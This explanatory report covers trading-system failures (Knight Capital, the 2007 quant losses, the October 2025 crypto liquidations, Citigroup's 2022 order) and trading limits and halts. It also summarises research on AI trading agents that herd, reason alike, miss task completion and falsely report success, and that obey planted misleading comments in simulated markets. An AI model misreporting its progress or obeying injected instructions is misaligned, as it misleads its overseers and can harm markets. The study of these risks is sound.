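Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported a trading loss of $461.1 million and a further charge of $143 million for damage to the firm's brand and competitive position. A group of investors put in $400 million to keep Knight in business, in exchange for stock convertible into 73% of the company. The following July, Knight merged with Getco, one of those investors.

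The trading loss was about 7% of the combined value of the unwanted positions. Knight had sold short nearly as much as it had bought, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost it little. The loss probably came mostly from Knight's own effect on prices. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built up large long positions rose by about 4% during the episode, while those with large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal. Knight had therefore bought at prices it had pushed up and sold at prices it had pushed down, and it then had to reverse those trades.

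Other people also traded at these distorted prices. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous close to above $14.

Much of this harm was a transfer. The SEC noted that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. The traders on the other side of Knight's trades must, as a group, have gained roughly what Knight lost. The outsiders who lost were those who happened to trade in the same direction as the router, such as an investor who bought Wizzard while Knight was buying it.

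Some of the damage lasted longer than the price changes. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found that large investors' trading costs in the affected stocks stayed higher for more than a week. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that spreads also widened by as much as a third on options to buy or sell the affected stocks at a set price. Part of a wider spread is a transfer to whoever supplies the liquidity, but the wider spread can also deter trades that would have benefited both sides.

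The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only beyond certain prices, which Mondo Visione listed. For Wizzard the cut-off was $4.68, so an investor who had paid $4.60, almost a third more than the previous night's price, had to keep the shares. After the flash crash, regulators had tightened the rules on cancelling mistaken trades so that traders would know which trades would be cancelled. The trading halts for individual stocks introduced after the crash also helped to limit the damage, according to a statement by Schapiro that the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012).

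Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, replied that "by any definition this was an error", the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. He later argued that a big mistake by a few employees was no reason to put a whole firm at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Schapiro saw no good reason "to socialize the losses", Financial Planning reported in *Schapiro*. Schapiro seems to have had the better argument, because the traders who dealt with Knight had done nothing wrong and cancelling their trades would have moved the cost of Knight's mistake onto them. But letting the trades stand did not help investors who had bought alongside the router at inflated prices.

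### Was it just a software failure?

There is a good case that the Knight Capital episode was a malfunction. The router used no machine learning, and its intended goal was harmless. A perfect optimiser told to fill 212 customer orders would have filled them and stopped, so the harm came from malfunction under Lindner and colleagues' test. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI trading agents, also classes the episode as a "robustness failure with no attacker".

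*Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for mathematically verifying programs, calls Knight's failure "a systemic breakdown of software engineering principles". It blames a deployment script that failed silently. The SEC's order mentions only the technician's omission, but the paper's broader verdict fits the order well. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

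One could argue that the router was not pursuing a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper on feedback in machines and animals, argues that purposeful behaviour depends on signals from the goal, which restrain actions that would otherwise overshoot it. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it works towards no final state. By this definition, Power Peg stopped being purposeful in 2005, when it lost its count of filled shares.

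Any system that works toward a target quantity needs a reliable measure of its progress, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them. Power Peg lost that measure but could still send orders to the right places and get them filled, so it did far more damage than a program that crashes. The damage also depended on missing information having the same effect as an unfinished order, which kept the router sending child orders. If the router had needed fresh confirmation that shares remained to be traded before sending each one, the same fault would have left some customers' orders unfilled, at far less cost.

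This second reading has limits, since a correct count only prevents a program from overshooting its target. The program that sold E-minis in 2010 kept a correct count and still helped cause a crash. A program told to earn as much profit as possible has no finishing point, so a count could not stop it.

Some recent AI agents have trouble recognising when they have finished, even though nothing in their code is broken. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop software for blind users. One agent correctly added a new sheet to an Excel file but did not signal that it was done and kept adding more. Failures to stop at the right point, including stopping too early, accounted for 19% of partly successful attempts. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), some agents in simulated physical tasks reached the goal but kept moving until they ran out of steps. Agents also often made the opposite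 error of reporting success before reaching the goal. Depending on the model, they had made no progress at all in 65–88% of these false reports.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked language models handling simulated customer-service cases to label each message with the stage the task had reached. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48–64% once it was complete. (GPT-6 Astra's figures ignore a formatting error in its replies.) All of their wrong labels on completed tasks named an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with the agent passing the customer to a person, which a model might reasonably consider unfinished. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not rely on a model's reports alone to decide whether to continue. Detecting completion was a much easier problem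 for Knight's router, which only had to count shares.

One remedy is to set limits that do not depend on the program's own measure of progress. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several that developers already use for AI agents, including caps on steps, time and spending. The Chicago Fed suggested similar limits for trading firms, such as caps on the number of orders in a given period and on the day's position. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. If Knight had connected its existing $2 million limit to the router, even that would probably have stopped the trading within seconds, before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

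## Many similar programs selling at once: August 2007, October 2025 and tests of AI agents

A position limit connected to Knight's router would have protected both Knight and the people trading alongside it. But when many firms have limits and own the same assets, the limits can do harm even if every program works as its owner intended. One firm's sales push prices down, the lower prices breach other firms' limits, and those firms have to sell too.

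Funds that pick shares by computer model seem to have sold at the same time in August 2007. The same thing happened much faster on cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025. Central banks are now studying whether AI trading agents could also sell together.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds with long records of steady profit lost far more than their models had led them to expect. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. Nearly all the funds used computer models to choose shares, and most of the worst hit were "market-neutral", meaning that for every dollar of shares they owned, they had sold short a dollar of other shares. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have cost them little. The losses began on Tuesday and grew on Wednesday, although share and bond markets as a whole were calm on both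 days.

Hedge funds do not disclose their holdings, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied an imitation. They simulated a simple "contrarian" strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. With N shares to choose from, its position in each one is

weight today = −(1 ÷ N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

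Suppose that yesterday one share rose 3%, a second stayed level and a third fell 3%. The strategy sells the first short, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. If the first then falls 1% and the third rises 1%, the strategy earns 1% on each side, for a total of 2% of the capital that US rules required for such a position.

Khandani and Lo did not suggest that anyone could earn the simulated profits, which ignore trading costs. They wanted a gauge of forced selling. The strategy makes money when prices that have moved out of line come back, much as a market maker does. It loses money when the same shares keep falling day after day, as they would if somebody had to sell a large portfolio regardless of price. They ran it on nearly all US shares priced above $5, with these results:

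| Day in August 2007 | Return | Compared with a typical day's variation in 2006 (0.52%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | 2.2 times |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | 5.4 times |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | 5.5 times |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | 11.4 times |

Over the whole week the strategy lost only 0.43%, which was not unusual. But many real funds had borrowed heavily. The simulated strategy's average profit had shrunk from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds facing a similar decline had to borrow more to keep up their returns. At the highest leverage Khandani and Lo mention, the three bad days would have cost a fund about a quarter of its capital. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday would have missed much of Friday's recovery.

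Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when one or more large funds or bank trading desks sold off a portfolio quickly, possibly because lenders wanted more collateral after losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares in the portfolio pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares that had been sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds used similar models and held similar positions, so they lost money both on the shares they owned and on those they had sold short. Many of them reduced their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same directions. By Friday the selling had ended and prices rebounded.

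On this account, the models had not broken down, and the funds that lost most were those whose holdings overlapped most with the seller's. These funds had no dealings with the seller, whose sales hurt them by moving prices. Much of what they lost became other traders' gains, since whoever bought from them on Thursday did well on Friday.

The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy and had no access to the funds' records. The simulation can show that something like a forced sale hit portfolios of this type, but not who sold, how much, or whether the other funds sold because of the first. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses "tentative". The quick rebound supports these hypotheses, because bad news about the companies themselves would have kept prices down. Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was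 collapsing, and found no sign of stress. That fits their view that funds trading shares had become more crowded and more closely tied to other markets by 2007, though it is only one comparison.

Khandani and Lo (2011) later returned to the question with records of individual trades in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They dated the main unwinding to the morning of Monday 6 August, after a smaller one on 1 August that lasted 45 minutes. They also found signs that firms acting as market makers temporarily withdrew money from 8 August. If those dates are right, the largest losses came after the main sale had ended, which makes the shortage of liquidity a bigger part of the explanation.

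### How forced selling feeds on itself

The same loop can start wherever traders borrow against similar assets or work under similar loss limits:

1. The price falls, for whatever reason.
2. The fall eats into borrowers' collateral or takes a fund past its loss limit.
3. The fund sells to get back within its limit, or the lender sells the borrower's assets.
4. Those sales push the price down again, which breaches the next set of limits.

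How far the price falls depends on a single number, g, the further fall that forced sales cause for each 1% the price has already dropped. If g stays constant and below 1, each round is smaller than the last and

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose every 1% fall forces $50 million of sales, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Then g is 0.5, and news that would justify a 4% fall lowers the price by 4% + 2% + 1% and so on, or 8% in total. If half the liquidity disappears, g rises to 1 and the selling continues until the borrowers run out of assets or new buyers arrive. In the earlier example of borrowers with $40 shares, a $1 fall forced sales that lowered the price by another $2.57, so g was well above 1.

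No single borrower has much effect on the total fall, just as no single program did in the earlier example of twenty programs selling in the same minute. If fifty equal borrowers make the forced sales in the 8% example, removing one reduces the total fall only to about 7.8%.

In 2007, people probably made many of the decisions to sell, even if they had set the loss limits in advance. Cryptocurrency exchanges leave those decisions to software.

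### The cryptocurrency liquidations of 10 October 2025

Much cryptocurrency trading takes place in perpetual futures. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes these as contracts with no expiry date in which a trader deposits only part of an asset's value, called margin, but takes on the full gains and losses of owning it. A trader who deposits $10,000 might take a $100,000 position in Bitcoin. If Bitcoin then falls 5%, the trader loses half the deposit, and a 10% fall wipes it out.

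Before that happens, once the account falls below a set threshold, the exchange's software takes over the position and sells it, often before the owner can react. Exchanges depend on this process, called liquidation, to stay solvent, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). Some exchanges also let traders use one pool of collateral for all their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that this saves money in calm markets but ties the whole portfolio to its weakest asset, so a fall in one obscure coin can force a trader out of positions in others.

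If the price drops too quickly, the sale may not cover what the trader owes. As a last resort, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side and takes some of their profits to cover the shortfall. Schapiro refused to pass Knight's losses on to the traders who had dealt with the firm, but cryptocurrency exchanges do something similar automatically, under rules they publish beforehand. Auto-deleveraging need not push the price down, because the exchange can match losers with winners directly without finding new buyers. It can still hurt a trader who owns Bitcoin and has bet against it only as a hedge, because closing the hedge exposes the trader to the rest of the fall.

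On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the most ever in a day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The data vendor Amberdata, in *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* (2025), counted $9.89 billion, presumably because it covered fewer exchanges. Of Amberdata's total, $6.93 billion came in the forty minutes after 20:50 UTC, including $3.2 billion in the minute of 21:15.

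These totals measure the size of the positions, not the money their owners lost. The trader with the $10,000 deposit would add roughly $90,000 to the total. Prices still fell very far. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of hourly prices for three smaller cryptocurrencies and found that all three had their worst hour at 21:00 that evening. Their prices fell by about 14% to 28% (reported in the paper as logarithmic returns of 15% to 32%).

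Auto-deleveraging began almost immediately afterwards. Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places the episode mainly in the five minutes from 21:16.

### How much was the news and how much the rules?

The tariff announcement gave traders a reason to sell, and the liquidation rules made some of them sell more. It is difficult to tell how much of the fall each caused. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven such cascades on the exchange Binance, points out that Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations. Researchers can see daily totals, but to track forced sales minute by minute, they have to infer them from effects such as a fall in the number of open contracts.

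*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven cascades and labels October 2025 as externally triggered, based on how Bitcoin's price behaved beforehand. A system close to breaking down from within often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and the price showed no such slowing before 10 October. But the paper notes that the label does not establish a cause. Another tariff announcement preceded the cascade of April 2025, and prices that month did show the slowing. The paper's subtitle describes the chain of liquidations as "subcritical", which corresponds to a g below 1. Such a chain dies out by itself, but it can still make a price fall several times larger if g is close to 1.

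The timing suggests that the rules mattered a lot. Amberdata places the first trigger more than five hours before the cascade began, yet 70% of the liquidations it counted fell within those forty minutes. A simple adjustment to news would not require forced sales on that scale. But further news about the tariffs could have arrived during the five hours. The safest reading is that the news started the fall and the forced sales made it faster and deeper, though nobody can yet measure their effect well.

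Malfunctions also played some part. FTI Consulting reports that some exchanges' interfaces froze, which prevented traders from reducing their risk or moving money between exchanges. The liquidation software seems to have worked as intended, closing accounts that fell below the threshold. By Lindner and colleagues' test, a perfect optimiser with the same instruction would have closed them too. The instruction protected the exchange but did not factor in the effect of the sales on everyone else's collateral.

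### Do AI agents follow the herd?

AI agents could add to such episodes by copying one another's trades, or by reaching the same decision separately because they reason alike. Researchers have found less copying than one might fear, but a good deal of similar reasoning.

The best evidence on copying comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They gave four language models a trading task that two economists had previously given to 32 finance professionals, and averaged the models' results. Participants trade an asset whose true value is either high or low. Each receives a private, imperfect clue about the value and can see what earlier participants did. The models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored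 their clue because of other participants' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models tended to trade against the crowd.

Following the crowd is sometimes profitable, because other people's trades reveal what they know. When Hansen and Lee explained this to the models, they followed the crowd more often, though still reluctantly. A firm that trains an agent to maximise profit might therefore make it less independent than the models in the experiment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that herding poses the same danger of extreme losses whether it is sensible or foolish.

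Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how models can share a mistake without copying anyone. The original experiment used neutral colours for the clues. When Hansen and Lee instead used red to mean that the asset was probably valuable and green to mean that it probably was not, the models gave very few rational answers, apparently because they had learned from human writing that green is good. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) studied language models in laboratory markets where each model's decisions affect the market the others face. Hansen and Lee report that the models' answers in that study varied less than people's do.

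### When agents reason alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this similarity directly. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and separated each model's orders into two parts. One was its response to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, which pushes the price towards the value. The other was everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or to analysts' opinions. If this second part is unrelated from one model to the next, it cancels out in a large crowd. If it is correlated, some of it remains:

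variance of the crowd's average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's second part, ρ is the average correlation between two models, and N is the number of traders. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of traders would have removed only about half of the variance.

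The correlation was stronger between more capable models. It did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, so using several suppliers might not help much. But the statistics are weaker than they look, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

Ross and colleagues next ran a simulated market over 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random and gradually replaced them with language models. The more models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, because the models agreed with each other and were right. Then they showed every model the same eight false comments in each round, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a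 market of only language models, the price was then five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures obedience to bad instructions. Real news is rarely so unanimous, but the result shows that agreement between agents can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on whether their shared information is correct. The models Hansen and Lee tested date from 2024 and early 2025. If more capable models do reason more alike, newer ones may be less independent than those results suggest.

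Some of the shared behaviour in the simulated market arose simply because all the agents started with the same cash and holdings. They therefore reached their limits at about the same time, whichever company had made the model. Using more varied models would not prevent this. Khandani and Lo think something close to this happened to the funds in 2007.

### Why testing one agent can miss the problem

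Aldridge and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three types of trading agent on cryptocurrency prices. One type sought steady profit, another received a bonus for trading often, and a "herd-follower" received a bonus for following recent price trends. The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of large losses, but also the shortest. The researchers trained each agent separately on past prices, which did not respond to its trades, and they describe the results as a pilot.

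Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, explains why those short spells are misleading. A herd-follower's own losses end quickly because it sells out, but its sales prolong the fall for everyone else. Aldridge shows this with a simple model in which each period's price change is

price change = β × (direction of the last change) + news

where direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If trend-followers dominate the market, β is positive. If traders who bet against the trend dominate, it is negative. When β is as large as a typical piece of news, a falling price falls again in the next period 84% of the time in the first market and 16% of the time in the second. Runs of falling prices therefore last 6.3 periods on average in one and 1.2 in the other. Yet the two markets have the same volatility and the same trading volume, so a regulator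 watching only those figures could not tell them apart. It would have to check whether one period's move tends to continue into the next.

The hourly prices in the study by Aldridge and colleagues showed almost no such tendency. Strong herding was not a constant feature of those markets, though it may still appear over minutes or only in a crisis.

Variety among traders dampens herding in several of these models, because some traders buy when others sell. But in Aldridge's model, agents that seek only profit earn more by joining the trend than by opposing it. Market makers trade against the trend while the spread makes that profitable, but they all leave together once enough money follows it. They return only after the amount of money following the trend has fallen well below the level at which they left. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*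 (2026) simulated 100 agents of four types in 500 runs and also treats market makers as the main channel through which crashes grow. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) models agents that interpret the market in similar ways. In its model, differences in the agents' risk appetite and learning speed absorb shocks up to a point, but the market becomes fragile well before the agents are identical.

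### What central banks have seen so far

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that AI agents reacting alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. In the speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Breeden raised the ideas of writing public policy aims into the agents' objectives and of having a market-wide kill switch.

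Much of the research described above uses very simple markets, and central banks are building a more detailed one. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The goal is to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, including under stress. The project was still under way in November 2026.

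That month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also recognised that agents could cause harm even when each worked as intended. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding financial firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so little can be inferred from it about how many of these agents trade.

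The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, described crowded selling in a real market, but by hedge funds, many of which had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds. As some of them reduced their positions, they appear to have helped push up yields on French government debt. Little of this spread to other markets, and trading in UK government bonds continued to work well.

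## Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022 and the limits placed on trading algorithms

A mistaken order should be easier to stop than crowded selling, which no single firm controls, because the order has to pass through one firm's systems before it reaches the market. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The company's controls blocked more than half of the order and suspended most of the rest, but the company still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and prices across continental Europe briefly dropped.

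Two UK regulators fined the company two years later. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through each control. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, also covers the four years before the order.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on an index of shares from around the world. To hedge part of the resulting risk, the trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was thousands of times larger than intended. The software created 349 orders from it to sell shares in 13 countries.

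The trader checked the size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A warning box then listed 711 messages, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Most concerned "soft" blocks, which traders could override, and the trader overrode them all at once. One soft block applied to any basket worth over $100 million, but its message was at the bottom of the list and, because the price data was missing, showed only that the basket's value could not be found. The other 65 messages concerned "hard" blocks, which no trader could override and which cancelled every order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final box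 showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Missing information helped Citigroup's mistaken order get through, as it had kept Knight's router trading. If the software had required a price before continuing, the order would have stopped at that step.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
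| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The execution algorithm spread each order over the day in line with the usual trading volume at each time. Unlike the percentage-of-volume program of 2010, it did not sell faster when others traded more, so it could not set off the same feedback loop. But the orders were so big that spreading them over the day still meant selling too fast. Selling $189 billion evenly over the remaining seven and a half hours of trading would have meant about $420 million a minute. The actual pace was about $100 million a minute, probably in large part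 because of the suspensions.

Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The order was almost certainly the main cause, given the timing and the quick recovery, though the FCA says only that it "coincided" with the drop. Citigroup lost $48 million, and other investors who sold during those minutes also got worse prices.

Citigroup's monitoring teams did not catch the mistake. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The covering team's staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and phoning Citigroup's own trading desks to find out what had caused the fall. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled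 the order.

The trader noticed the error at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three more minutes.

The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. By Lindner and colleagues' test, the harm came from the goal as specified, since even a perfect optimiser given the same order would have tried to sell the full $189 billion. The seller in 2010 had wanted to sell the quantity it entered, whereas Citigroup's quantity was a mistake.

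### The missing limits

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup had never extended it to the European desk. Another hard limit blocked any order above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but it did not apply to orders sent through execution algorithms. The FCA found that either limit would have stopped the whole basket had it applied.

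A third limit was in place but too loose. It suspended selling in a share once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the volatility at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. At 15%, the limit suspended only eight orders.

Citigroup fixed all three within two weeks. The new basket limit was also $4 billion, which would stop a repeat of the same mistake. A basket ten times the intended size, at $580 million, would still pass, though other limits might catch some of its orders. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but also block more sales that clients wanted.

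A limit on order size contributed to an earlier loss at Citigroup. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same number at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. Without a matching sale, this order pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

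Splitting the order got around the limit, so a cap on each small order does little to restrain an execution algorithm. The cap has to apply to the whole order before the algorithm divides it. Who can change the cap also matters. On another Citigroup desk, traders changed a maximum-size setting 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case.

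### What triggers each limit

Some limits work inside a firm, before its orders reach the market. Others work at the exchange and apply to everyone trading there.

| Limit | Trigger | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | An order exceeds a set value, number of shares or share of normal volume | Mistyped or runaway orders |
| Price collar | An order's price, or the market's move since it arrived, is outside a set range | Trades at absurd prices |
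| Exposure threshold | A firm's or customer's orders exceed a preset total | Losses the firm cannot cover |
| Kill switch | A person or an automatic rule activates it | Continued trading by a faulty program |
| Single-stock price band | A share's price moves too far from its recent average | Sudden collapses or spikes in one share |
| Market-wide halt | A whole index falls too far in a day | Panic selling and a general loss of liquidity |

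In the United States, exposure thresholds are part of the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and Knight broke in 2012. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. If a customer with a $10 million limit has already used $9 million, the broker must refuse a further order for $2 million, even if the order looks normal.

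Price bands replaced the simpler halts for individual shares that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A band like this would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at one cent. Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, except late in the day. If it falls 20%, trading stops until the next day.

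UK rules retained from EU law require every firm that uses trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw its unexecuted orders. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that firms must also test their algorithms under extreme but plausible market conditions and assess their own compliance every year. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. At Knight, it would have stopped the unwanted positions from growing, but the firm would still have had to get rid of them. Someone also has to realise that the switch is needed, which took ten minutes at Citigroup.

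All these limits depend on the size, speed or price of trading, and none requires knowing the program's goal. The same cap can block orders caused by a typing error, a software bug or a strategy that a program has learned. But a limit can also block harmless trades, like the matched orders in 2018, and it will miss any harm caused by trading within the permitted range. If twenty firms sell at once, each can be well within its own limits, and only the limits at the exchange respond to their combined effect on prices.

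### Do trading halts help?

A halt gives people time to check the news and decide whether to buy at the new price. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 may have worked this way, although its effect is uncertain. Market-wide halts interrupted US trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members had helped design and run the system, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts.

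Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied pauses in individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange. They found that the pauses helped traders arrive at a new price but that spreads and volatility were higher afterwards, so a pause can serve its main purpose and still leave the market less liquid for a while.

Halts caused more obvious trouble on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening amid worries about China's economy. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds, of which SPY is one. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning many of the shares the funds held opened late, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases. One fund that held equal amounts of every company in the S&P 500 fell by more than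 40% at its worst, while the index was never down much more than 5%.

The halts then made these gaps harder to close. Arbitrageurs could not buy a cheap fund while it was halted, and those who had already bought one could not be sure they could sell it. The price bands also slowed the recovery, because a fund that had fallen much too far could rise only a little before triggering another halt. Trading in some funds stopped and restarted repeatedly. Each halt protected traders in one security from a bad price, but together the halts interrupted the trading that would have corrected prices. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

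Traders may also rush to sell before a halt begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a halt starts at a 7% fall and the market is down 6%. Someone who has to sell that day may sell immediately for fear of being unable to later, which pushes prices closer to the halt. Subrahmanyam (1994) made this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In a more recent model, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold and are more likely to reach it than without the rule.

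China provided an example in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first trading day of the year and again three days later. Each time, it fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule that week. Investors were also reacting to bad economic news, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the selling was a rush to sell before trading stopped. Still, the second threshold was so close to the first that anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to hurry.

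### New rules and AI agents

Recent rule changes have mostly refined the existing limits. In 2020 the CFTC dropped a plan for detailed rules on trading algorithms and instead required futures exchanges to have their own rules and controls to prevent disruption. The EU amended its main law on financial markets in 2024 to make exchanges publish more about when and how they halt trading. The UK's FCA reviewed a sample of firms that trade with their own money, and the law firm CMS reports that most understood the rules on algorithmic trading but varied significantly in how well they complied.

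Existing UK rules apply whatever technology a program uses. Breeden has questioned whether they will remain enough, because they were not written with autonomous agents in mind and people probably won't be able to approve every action an agent takes. Earlier in 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed, citing, among other things, its work with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

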